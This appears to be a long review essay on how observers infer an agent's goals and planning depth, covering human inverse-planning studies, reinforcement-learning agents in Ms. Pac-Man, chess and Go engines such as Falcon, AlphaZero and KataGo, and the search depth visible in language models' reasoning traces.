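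The 314 spectators watched each video until it stopped partway through, then estimated where the player would move next. Collins and colleagues measured the gap between these estimates and each model's predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The one-step model's gap was 0.15 smaller than the expert model's and 0.09 smaller than random play's, so the expert model matched the spectators' estimates less well than random play did. In some positions, the expert model put most of its probability on strong moves that beginners find counter-intuitive.

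Someone with such expectations would give a far-sighted move a low probability whatever the player's goal. But the spectators weren't asked to infer goals, and they were watching beginners, whom a shallow planner model describes accurately. The study doesn't show what they would expect from a player they knew to be strong. Even among beginners, models with more lookahead fitted about as well as shallow ones towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained to consider.

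### When a goal can be reached in many ways

Observers can also go wrong by considering too few plans. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot that must collect three parts of a key before it can open a door of the same colour. The robot's path so far seems to lead to the orange door, but there was a shorter way to collect the orange parts, so an observer who compares every route will infer that the robot wants the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people often choose orange because they don't notice the shorter route.

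They tested this idea with 47 adults in Japan. Participants saw part of the path of an agent that was collecting coloured shapes on a grid, and rated how likely it was to be making each of four products. Full inverse planning considers every plan p that would achieve a goal g:

P(a | g) ∝ Σ_p P(a | p) P(p | g)

The alternative model replaces P(a | p), the probability of the observed actions a under a plan p, with P(p | a), a measure of how predictable the plan looks after those actions. Plans that need little further travel score higher, so the observer focuses more on the easy ways of finishing.

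People's ratings correlated at 0.916 with the alternative model and 0.765 with full inverse planning. Across the nine tasks, full inverse planning tended to fit worse when the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect, while the alternative did not. The researchers deliberately chose layouts where the two models disagreed, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary situations. A few participants' ratings matched full inverse planning better than the alternative.

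This bias matters for an observer of a deep planner, because a route the agent didn't take can be evidence about its goal. If a chess engine passes up a quick win, only a spectator who can see the win can take that as a sign that the engine isn't trying to win.

### Making allowance for an agent's limits

People readily allow for agents that foresee less than they do. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) had people watch agents make mistakes in two of the worlds used to test SIPS, the maze with gems and the lettered blocks. When an agent wasted its key and could no longer reach the red gem, people and SIPS still recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door. A Boltzmann observer instead favoured the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key.

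In the maze, a model that allowed for short-sighted plans and accidental actions correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people, similar to the correlation for SIPS in its earlier pilot. In the blocks task, the model also allowed for the agent misspelling its word, and it correlated at 0.86 with the judgements of 27 people. The Boltzmann model handled short-sighted plans well in the blocks task, probably because the agents had to undo only one or two actions, which looked like random slips.

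The fitted models also indicate roughly how much planning people attribute to an agent. Alanqary and colleagues tried four search budgets, which averaged 18, 36, 38 and 76 states. The smallest budget best matched people's judgements in both worlds. That may be because the researchers had designed many of the agents' paths to include mistakes.

An agent may also plan with a simplified picture of its surroundings. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, asked 100 people to watch someone walk through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some walls had gaps, drawn in a lighter colour, that not every walker noticed. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but went to yellow in two of the mazes, because the only way to pink was through a gap they had not noticed.

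In this harder case, 70% of participants correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. A standard IRL program, which assumed the walker knew about the gaps, was confidently wrong. A program that inferred both the walker's preference and their beliefs about the maze inferred the preference correctly. Its results also correlated more closely with people's judgements (0.97 against 0.76), although these figures come from only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might miss the gaps, so they didn't have to think of this explanation themselves.

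People also take an agent's body into account. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw an agent's first action on a set of blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to build. Their judgements about goals and actions correlated at 0.88 with a model of embodied planning. In a second experiment, participants saw blocks before and after an agent rearranged them and judged whether it had used one hand or two.

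These studies suggest that unaided observers start by assuming an agent plans only a fairly short way ahead. In new games, people seem to expect about one move of lookahead, and in more complex tasks they give most weight to plans that are easy to foresee. But most of the agents in these studies were people, or simple programs that behaved like people, so the assumption was often correct. The studies don't show that people would keep making it when watching an agent they knew to be a much better planner.

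Allowing for a planner's greater foresight is also a different task from the one in Rane and colleagues' study, where participants could see the gaps that a walker had missed. Someone watching a deeper planner misses gaps that the planner sees.

### People watching trained agents

In some experiments, people try to identify the goals of agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that earn reward. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The first earned reward for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and ghosts, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to lose lives quickly.

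The researchers showed 100 people a moment from a game and one of four kinds of explanation, then asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
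| Image showing what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Explanations that showed part of the agent's future worked better than those limited to its next action. Even with the video, participants identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, and slightly more thought it was pursuing energy pills and ghosts. Participants were often overconfident. When they saw only a description of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

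With that description, participants chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although each of the four goals was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to believe an agent is trying to lose. In inverse planning terms, the participants may have given an unfamiliar goal too low a prior. Each question concerned a single moment of play, so the results are little evidence of what people could infer from a whole game.

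People may also mistake a means for an end when they watch a trained agent. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent that only wants to reach the exit will learn to avoid the holes. A follow-up study with 34 people doesn't test goal inference in the same way, because the researchers explained the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand.

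Even researchers can find it hard to say what an agent prefers. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to judge the priorities of agents trained on a driving task and on Ms. Pac-Man. One Pac-Man agent received a reward of 1 for an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze had so many of them. To decide what each agent preferred, the researchers watched several full games and checked the values it had learned. An observer who correctly identified what the agent pursued could therefore still misjudge its reward for each item.

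Participants judged these priorities better when they could see how much of each kind of reward the agent expected from an action. Seeing the agent in decisive situations also helped in Ms. Pac-Man, but less. In a similar test in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), people saw explanations of an agent's choices and then judged which of two kinds of reward it preferred. Both studies gave people information that ordinary inverse planning lacks.

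The task in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer to inverse planning. Participants knew which features, such as mud and recharging, affected a robot's reward, but had to watch the robot to infer how much each one mattered. They then predicted its path in new environments. The researchers chose demonstrations to help people learn, whereas an overseer usually has to work with whatever the agent does.

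None of these experiments varies how far the agent searches. The Ms. Pac-Man agents don't search while playing, because they choose the action with the highest learned value. People's difficulty in identifying these agents' goals therefore can't be due to deep search, and the results don't show how much harder the task would become if the agents looked further ahead.

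## Game engines: recovering what they value and misreading their moves

Unlike the Ms. Pac-Man agents, chess and Go engines search while they play, and they look much further ahead than the people watching them. Programmers build them to win, so their final goal is rarely in doubt, and most attempts to learn what an engine values have tried to recover its evaluation function.

### What a move reveals about the evaluation function

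A conventional chess engine can store its goal and its evaluation function in the same table of numbers. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) gives typical values for the pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen, and an arbitrarily large number for the king, such as 200 or a billion. The king's value represents the goal, since losing the king loses the game. The other values estimate how much each piece helps a player win. For Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, engineers set several thousand parameters by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

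Search makes these estimates hard to recover from moves. Suppose an engine adds a bonus of 44 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) for having both bishops, and it can either keep them or exchange one for a knight of equal value. If it looks one ply ahead, it keeps the bishops, and an observer learns that the bonus is greater than zero. But if a deeper search finds that the exchange wins a rook by force, and the engine values a rook at 478 centipawns, it will make the exchange as long as the bonus is below 478. The observer then learns only that the bonus is less than the value of a rook, which was already clear.

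The deeper the search, the more often forced consequences of this kind decide the move. If the engine can follow every line to the end of the game, it knows whether each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss, and it doesn't need its evaluation function. Conversely, Igami points out that a perfect evaluation function would make search unnecessary. Engines search because their evaluation functions are approximate.

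A deep engine's moves reveal more about its evaluation function in quiet positions, where nothing is forced and the choice depends on small differences between the positions at the end of its search. But to use those moves, the observer has to know which positions the engine compared, and finding them means repeating the search.

### Reverse-engineering Falcon

An observer who can see the engine's scores can avoid much of this difficulty. David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2017), in *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*, first presented in 2008, used scores to imitate Falcon, a grandmaster-level chess program. Falcon's evaluation function has more than 100 parameters and several thousand lines of code. The researchers treated it as unknown and tried to reproduce its scores with a simpler function of fewer than 40 parameters.

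They picked one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games, had Falcon search each position to a depth of 2 plies, and recorded the score. They used half the positions for fitting and kept the other half for testing. A genetic algorithm then looked for parameters that gave similar scores. It started with 1,000 random evaluation functions, combined the better ones, made occasional random changes, and repeated the process for 300 generations. The error of a candidate function i was its average distance from Falcon's scores:

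E_i = (1/N) Σ_p |S_Falcon(p) − S_i(p)|

Here S_Falcon(p) is Falcon's score for position p, S_i(p) is the candidate's score, and N is the number of positions, 1,000 in each generation.

The best random candidates were wrong by more than 130 centipawns on average. By about the 35th generation the best error was below 50, and after 300 generations it was 28, with a population average of 47. The best candidate's error on the 5,000 test positions was 30, so the fit also held on positions not used for fitting. The run took less than eight minutes.

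The researchers also had a hand-tuned program, Maestro, which used the same search code as Falcon and the same small set of parameters as the imitation. This let them measure how much the fitted values improved play. The last match in the table comes from *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (David, Koppel and Netanyahu, 2017), an extended version of the study with longer games.

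| Match | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon against hand-tuned Maestro | 300 | 199–101 |
| Imitation against hand-tuned Maestro | 300 | 202.5–97.5 |
| Falcon against the imitation | 300 | 151.5–148.5 |
| Imitation against Falcon, longer games | 1,000 | 544.5–455.5 |

The imitation was at least as strong as the original. David and colleagues suggest two reasons for its slight lead in the longer match. Its smaller evaluation function runs faster, so it can search more positions in the same time. It also learned from scores that already included a 2-ply search, so some of Falcon's lookahead became part of the imitation's evaluation function. An observer examining that function would find knowledge that Falcon gets partly from searching. Neural networks can absorb lookahead too, and researchers have found signs of lookahead inside chess networks.

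The two programs are equally strong but may value different things. The researchers didn't compare the fitted parameters with Falcon's own or report how often the programs chose the same move. The average error of 28 centipawns is about a third of the 83 that the imitation assigned to a pawn, enough to reverse a close decision. The imitation also gave no weight to the queen's mobility, but that may not mean Falcon ignored it. The imitation used fewer than 40 parameters to approximate Falcon's more than 100, so some of them probably capture the combined effect of several.

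Three advantages helped the experiment work, and an observer who sees only an unfamiliar agent's moves has none of them. First, the researchers had Falcon's score for every position, so they didn't have to infer its preferences from its choices. Second, the scores came from a shallow search, so forced consequences hid little of the evaluation function. Third, the imitation used Falcon's search code, so the researchers didn't have to guess how Falcon turned its scores into moves.

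### Learning from moves alone

The same group later dropped the scores and used only the moves that grandmasters had played (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2017, *Simulating Human Grandmasters*). They again took one position from each of 10,000 games, this time only positions where the player to move went on to win. A genetic algorithm adjusted 35 parameters so that a program searching one ply ahead would choose the grandmaster's move as often as possible.

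This comparison showed only whether a candidate function matched the move in each position, not how far off it was, as a score would. The best candidate matched 32.4% of the moves used for fitting and 30.7% of those kept for testing. Even so, when the researchers gave this function to a program with a full search, the program played about evenly with Crafty, an established chess engine, scoring 254.5 to 245.5 over 500 games.

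Grandmasters look more than one ply ahead. A one-ply model can explain their moves only by the positions those moves immediately lead to, so any lookahead it captures must go into the evaluation function. Lookahead could be mistaken for values in the same way at the fork with the coins and the guard. The mistake did no harm here because the researchers wanted a strong chess program and didn't need an accurate account of what grandmasters think.

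The researchers ran the procedure ten times from different random starting points and got ten programs of similar strength, with different parameters and somewhat different styles. Some of the variation may come from the genetic algorithm settling on different imperfect solutions, so it doesn't prove that the values can't be identified from the moves. Still, someone who ran the procedure only once would not have seen that the results vary.

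The earlier Falcon papers proposed using imitations to identify players. An observer would build an imitation of each player and see which one agreed best with the moves of an unlabelled game. The same idea could in principle distinguish engines with different goals. But David and colleagues gained no further insight from preliminary tests fitting the games of individual grandmasters, and they concluded that one-ply searches could capture only a generic grandmaster style.

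Bonanza, a program for shogi (Japanese chess), used a deeper model of the player. Its developer, Kunihito Hoki, gave it an evaluation function with 50 million parameters, far too many to set by hand. He estimated them from 50,000 official professional games, or about 5 million moves, and added 50,000 online games to cover rare positions. For each setting θ of the parameters, the program searched L moves ahead and calculated the value V of every legal move. Hoki then adjusted θ to make the professionals' actual moves as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the scale of V.

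Igami shows that the procedure is equivalent to one the economist John Rust used in 1987 to infer the preferences of Harold Zurcher, a city bus manager in Wisconsin, from his decisions to replace bus engines. An inner calculation predicts what someone with given preferences would do, and an outer one adjusts the preferences until the predictions fit the person's actual decisions.

Hoki had to choose the depth L in advance. He also assumed that the opponent searched and valued positions in the same way. Igami points out that real players differ in ability and beliefs, and suggests that developers allow for this. The later model of human chess relaxed the assumption of a fixed search budget by making the budget a latent variable.

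Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship in 2006, and most later shogi programs copied its method. This is good evidence that the estimated values were useful, but weaker evidence that they were the professionals' own. There were ten times as many parameters as official moves, and the data probably left many parameters poorly determined.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, got its evaluation function in a different way. Its developers first trained a network to predict the next move in games between strong players. According to Igami, it correctly predicted 55.7% of moves it had not seen, compared with 27% for a much simpler model. The developers improved this network by having it play versions of itself, then used it to generate games and recorded who won. They trained a second network on 30 million positions, each from a different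 game, to predict the winner.

This method requires no assumption about how far people look ahead, because the first network predicts their moves without modelling how people chose them. The goal enters later, when the rules of Go determine who won each simulated game. With a different winning condition, the same predicted moves would have produced a different evaluation function. All these methods estimate how to reach a goal that the researchers already knew.

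### How AlphaZero's moves mislead people

An engine's moves can be hard to interpret even when we know it plays to win. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked four leading grandmasters to compare their own choices with those of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one queen endgame, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to g4 and forced a draw. One grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong, and called g4 "in a practical sense the worst one" of all the drawing moves.

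AlphaZero assumes an opponent as strong as itself. If every reasonable move leads to a draw against such an opponent, AlphaZero has no reason to prefer the one that would be hardest for a person to answer. Human players expect mistakes and try to provoke them, so someone who interpreted g4 as a human move might conclude that AlphaZero was playing for a draw.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the error. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the program is playing for a win or for a draw. The observer believes that keeping the game complicated gives a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of a draw, while g4 draws for certain. With a value of 1 for achieving the goal, 0 for failing, and β = 20, the observer expects a program playing for a win to choose g4 with probability 0.119, and one playing for a draw to choose it with probability 0.881. After seeing g4, the observer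 thinks there is only a 12% chance that the program is playing for a win.

If the observer instead assumes, as AlphaZero does, that the opponent will make no mistakes, both moves lead to a draw. Each move then has a probability of 0.5 under either goal, so the observer's odds stay even, and g4 is not evidence of which result the program was pursuing. Searching deeper would not correct the first observer, who is wrong about how AlphaZero models its opponent.

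AlphaZero's slow wins can be just as misleading. Its training doesn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes takes a slow route to victory where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. An observer who assumed that the program discounted later rewards might infer from the delay that it placed little value on winning.

AlphaZero can also seem to enjoy risk. In another position, it kept the queens on the board although its opponent appeared to have a dangerous attack. The grandmaster who studied the position would have worried about that attack, but AlphaZero had found a tactical answer. Keeping the queens on was probably safe for a program that could calculate the consequences.

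One of the grandmasters' puzzles shows how far ahead the purpose of a move can lie. AlphaZero, playing White, moved its bishop to g5, where Black could attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop would then retreat to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, which seems more natural. In one important line, however, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop on the ninth ply, counting the move to g5 as the first. White then stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king exposed, but is losing if it isn't. An observer searching four plies ahead would see only that the bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

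#### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to find such moves. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, representing each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. For a position in its search tree, they compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one and looked for a vector v that satisfied

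v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

where z_t⁺ contains the network's activations at step t of the preferred line and z_t⁻ those at the same step of the worse line. The dot measures how strongly the activations point in the direction of v. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose one with the smallest total weight, to leave out irrelevant features. For concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

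The researchers kept only concepts that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero predict the stronger version's moves, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were no better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. The method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions in the network, so it would miss any that the network represents in another way.

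The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. Their agreement with AlphaZero rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

All four grandmasters improved, which suggests that seeing an engine's calculations can help an expert predict its later moves. But the study was small and had no comparison group, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so practice or easier puzzles may account for some of the gain. After the lesson, three of the four still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles. The grandmasters also knew throughout that AlphaZero was playing to win, so they only had to learn how it pursued that goal.

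### Why AlphaGo gave up points

In Go, the player with the higher score wins, and the size of the lead does not matter. According to Igami, AlphaGo's value network estimates the probability of winning. Commentators noticed that when AlphaGo was ahead, it sometimes gave up points it could have kept. Someone who thought it was trying to maximize territory would have seen these moves as mistakes.

Suppose one move gives AlphaGo a 95% chance of winning and an expected lead of 20 points, while another gives it a 97% chance and an expected lead of 2. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will choose the second, even though its expected lead is 18 points smaller.

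An observer who allows for both motives can learn something from this choice. Let the agent's value for a move be

U = P(win) + w × (expected lead)

where w is the value of one point, measured against a value of 1 for winning. The agent prefers the safer move only if 0.02 is greater than 18w, so w must be less than about 0.0011. In other words, the agent would not give up more than about a ninth of a percentage point of its winning chances to gain a point. An observer who left P(win) out of the formula could explain the same move only by supposing that the agent had blundered or wanted to lose territory.

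KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, includes both the result and the score in its objective. This favors keeping points that AlphaGo would give away, although how often KataGo keeps them depends on the weight of the score. The two programs could search equally deeply from the same position and choose different moves because their objectives differ slightly. An observer who assumed that both maximize only their chance of winning might wrongly attribute KataGo's choice to a weaker search or evaluation function.

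### When a sacrifice is really a blunder

A strong engine can also lose stones without meaning to. KataGo misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring, treating them as safe when the opponent can capture them. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes how researchers discovered the problem by training another program to beat KataGo. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.)

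More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The opposing program, which ran only 600 simulations per move, won every game when KataGo used no tree search, 96% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% when it ran 10 million. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo was far stronger than any human player. The weakness remained in July 2023, despite attempts by the researchers and KataGo's lead developer to fix it.

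Search helps only if it reaches a position whose score reflects the danger. If the evaluation function scores a doomed group as safe at the end of most lines, examining more lines can repeat the mistake. According to CHAI, KataGo detects the danger only when it is too late to save the group.

An observer who knows how deeply KataGo searches could easily mistake this for a deliberate sacrifice. Suppose the observer starts out 99% sure that the program is playing to win, and gives a 1% chance that it is playing to lose. The observer thinks a program playing to win would abandon such a large group only once in a thousand similar positions, while one playing to lose would do so half the time. When the group dies, the observer's probability that the program is playing to lose rises from 1% to 83%.

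If the observer knows about the faulty evaluation and thinks that a program trying to win would lose the group 40% of the time, the probability that the program is trying to lose rises only to 1.2%. The two calculations differ only in the observer's assumption about the evaluation function.

Access to the engine's scores would help separate the two explanations. After a planned sacrifice, the engine's estimate of its winning chances should stay roughly the same, because the search has already accounted for the loss. After a blunder like KataGo's, the estimate should fall sharply once the search finds the danger. Someone who sees only the moves has to wait for compensation to appear later, and may not recognise it when it does.

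### Inferring the rules of an unknown game

Faulty evaluation is not a problem in a thought experiment where the players are perfect. An observer has records of their games and knows the legal moves, but the game is unfamiliar and the observer doesn't know how to win it. Can the observer work out the winning condition?

Connect Four is simple enough to try this with. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and the first to line up four discs wins. Victor Allis solved the game in 1988. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the first player can always win by starting in the middle column.

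Every recorded game would stop as soon as someone lined up four discs, so the observer would quickly discover what ends the game. But the observer couldn't tell whether lining up four discs wins or loses, even by looking at who completes the line. In the ordinary game, the first player completes the line and wins. In a reversed version where four in a row loses, the second player can force a win, so the first player again completes the line.

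To tell the two games apart, the observer has to consider the moves the players could have made instead. Suppose a player has seven legal moves and chooses the only one that completes a line of four. Under the ordinary rule, a perfect player is certain to choose that move if no other move keeps a forced win. Under the reversed rule, a perfect player would choose it only if all seven moves lost, and then with probability one in seven if it chose at random. The move therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary rule by at least seven.

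Perfect play can also make the goal harder to infer. A perfect player in a lost position has no reason to prefer one losing move to another, and one in a winning position may choose any move that keeps the win, even if it passes up an immediate win. AlphaZero likewise treated all drawing moves alike. Players who tried to win quickly and delay defeat would be easier to interpret because, under the ordinary rule, they would complete lines at once and block their opponents' lines.

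The observer must also calculate perfect play under every rule it considers, which is possible for Connect Four but not for chess. The final positions can suggest which rules to consider. For example, if all the games end with four in a row, the observer can try rules about lines, but it gets no such clue from an agent whose work never ends.

### Explaining moves by motifs

Perfect play in chess is out of reach, so an observer can use an engine's search instead. Press and Golubev do this to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Stockfish plays out several continuations after its best move and after a weaker alternative. A language model then looks for motifs, properties such as a dangerous passed pawn, that are present in the positions reached after the better move and absent from those reached after the weaker one. The model writes each motif as a short program that returns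 true or false for any position.

A motif can fit the examples without explaining anything. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the good continuations from the bad ones, but it was also true in similar positions where Black had lost the advantage through a later mistake. Press and Golubev test every motif on eight new good positions, eight bad ones and eight of these near misses, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

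Their method, BinProp, first builds a collection of general motifs. The language model proposes one motif at a time, and BinProp tests it on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if this difference is greater than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a particular move, it ranks the motifs by

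Δ(f) × fit(f)

where Δ(f) is the difference between how often motif f occurs in winning and losing positions, and fit(f) measures how well it separates the continuations of the two moves.

BinProp improved the scores of all eight language models that Press and Golubev tested. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 29.6% with BinProp, up from 3.1% when it proposed motifs directly. The motifs also contained some knowledge of chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluation functions from sets of ten motifs, and the functions built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better, with a correlation of 0.66. But 29.6% is low, and even the best model's motifs usually failed on at least one of the three groups of positions.

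Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those the models gave directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the overall preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where at least three-quarters of the players agreed, they chose the higher-scoring explanation in 68.4% of responses, and the lower end of the confidence interval was just above 50%.

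Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well motifs distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A passed pawn may appear in most of the good continuations even if Stockfish chose the move because of something else in them. The method also takes the goal as given, because before searching for motifs it sorts positions into good and bad using Stockfish's own scores, which assume that each side is trying to win.

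## Looking at the search directly: reasoning traces and network internals

An observer can sometimes get direct evidence of how far ahead an agent looks. Some language models write out the moves they are considering and the replies they expect before they choose a move, so the observer can count the plies. Researchers can also look inside a neural network for signs of the moves it is planning. Both kinds of evidence could improve the planner model that inverse planning requires.

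### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured search depth in the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. They held a tournament in which 27 language models played 1,404 games, four for each pair. They could see only summaries of the reasoning for 13 models, so they analysed the 9,696 full traces from the other 14.

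A separate model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a search tree. Each first move the player considered became a branch, each reply it expected branched off that move, and so on. To check these trees, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces and agreed with GPT-5 about the maximum depth in 98.6% of them.

The maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. People playing the same game are estimated to search 4 to 6 plies deep, but that estimate comes from fitting a program to their moves, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Models that searched more won more often, but the benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. After Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves considered, depth did not help predict a model's win rate.

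### Depth written and depth used

A trace can contain long lines of play that have no effect on the move. To find out whether they mattered, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from its tree. Their evaluation function h scored a position by counting features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. They then compared several backup rules, which determine how scores deeper in the tree affect the value of the first move. Three of the rules are versions of one formula:

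V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V(s*)

Here s* is the next position in the tree that is best for the side to move, and V(s) is h(s) where a line ends. γ is the weight on deeper positions, not a discount on delayed rewards. A full-tree rule sets γ to 1, so only the ends of the lines count. A myopic rule sets γ to 0 and ignores everything after the first move. A third rule estimates γ from the data. For comparison, a "no-tree" rule applies h to every legal move, including those the trace never mentioned.

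Suppose a trace contains two candidate moves. The first leads to a position worth 5, but the trace includes a reply that lowers it to −10. The second leads to a position worth 3, and the best reply lowers it to 2. The full-tree rule picks the second move and the myopic rule picks the first. With γ = 0.2, the moves are worth 2 and 2.8, so even this small weight on the replies reverses the myopic choice.

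For all 13 models with enough data to fit these rules, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The estimated γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of features, three models had γ between 0.21 and 0.44, meaning they still gave some weight to deeper positions.

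A myopic rule can still reflect some foresight. An opponent with an unblocked row of three threatens to win on the next ply, and h counts that threat without any search. The models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats also won more often. Calling these models short-sighted therefore describes how they use search, and their evaluation of positions may still include some lookahead.

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how many plies ahead it went. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the player the rest as its own reasoning, and asked it to move again. They always left out the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so the player couldn't just repeat it.

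| Other paragraphs removed | How often the move changed, for the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed alternative | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move except first-ply paragraphs | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but keeping second-ply paragraphs too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

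Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the written reasoning clearly influenced it. But putting back only the first-ply paragraphs was enough to restore nearly all the original choices. Deeper search could still have shaped some of those paragraphs, because a paragraph that names only the candidate move counts as first-ply even if it gives a verdict the model reached after examining several replies.

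Even so, an observer shouldn't assume that the agent's choice relied on a search as deep as the one in its trace. At the fork with the coins and the guard, an observer who overestimates the depth could mistake an agent that wants the coins but doesn't look far ahead for one that wants to avoid the guard.

### How far newer agents look ahead

These results come from one board game and from models with readable traces. Stronger models have since appeared, and some agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, reports that the length of tasks they can complete has grown roughly exponentially. It also distinguishes what a model can do in one step from what the system built around it can reliably finish over many steps.

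An agent could work on a task for a day without ever looking far ahead, by repeatedly choosing a sensible next step and checking the result. The length of a task therefore doesn't show how deeply the agent plans. In some agents, developers set the planning horizon themselves. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned a whole task before acting with agents that planned one step at a time. On well-defined data tasks, the two were about equally accurate, so an observer couldn't have inferred the horizon from the agents' accuracy but could have found it in the software.

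Other studies measure how far a model can plan without writing anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map in which several equally long paths lead out from a centre. The model had to name the first step towards a given endpoint in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers). The paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route to choose correctly.

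A small network trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off. Models trained on five-step routes could then solve routes of up to eight steps. These measures are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than random guessing for at least one number of paths. When Xu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, the models solved twenty-step routes, the longest in the study.

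The limit depends partly on training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass after training on a mix of short and long routes. Models seem to plan less far ahead in ordinary writing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that some Qwen-3 models represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a". Larger models were better at this, but even they seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

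*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that processing inside language-model agents becomes more dynamic as their planning horizon grows. "Deeper" in the title refers to how agents use the network's layers, not to how many steps ahead they foresee.

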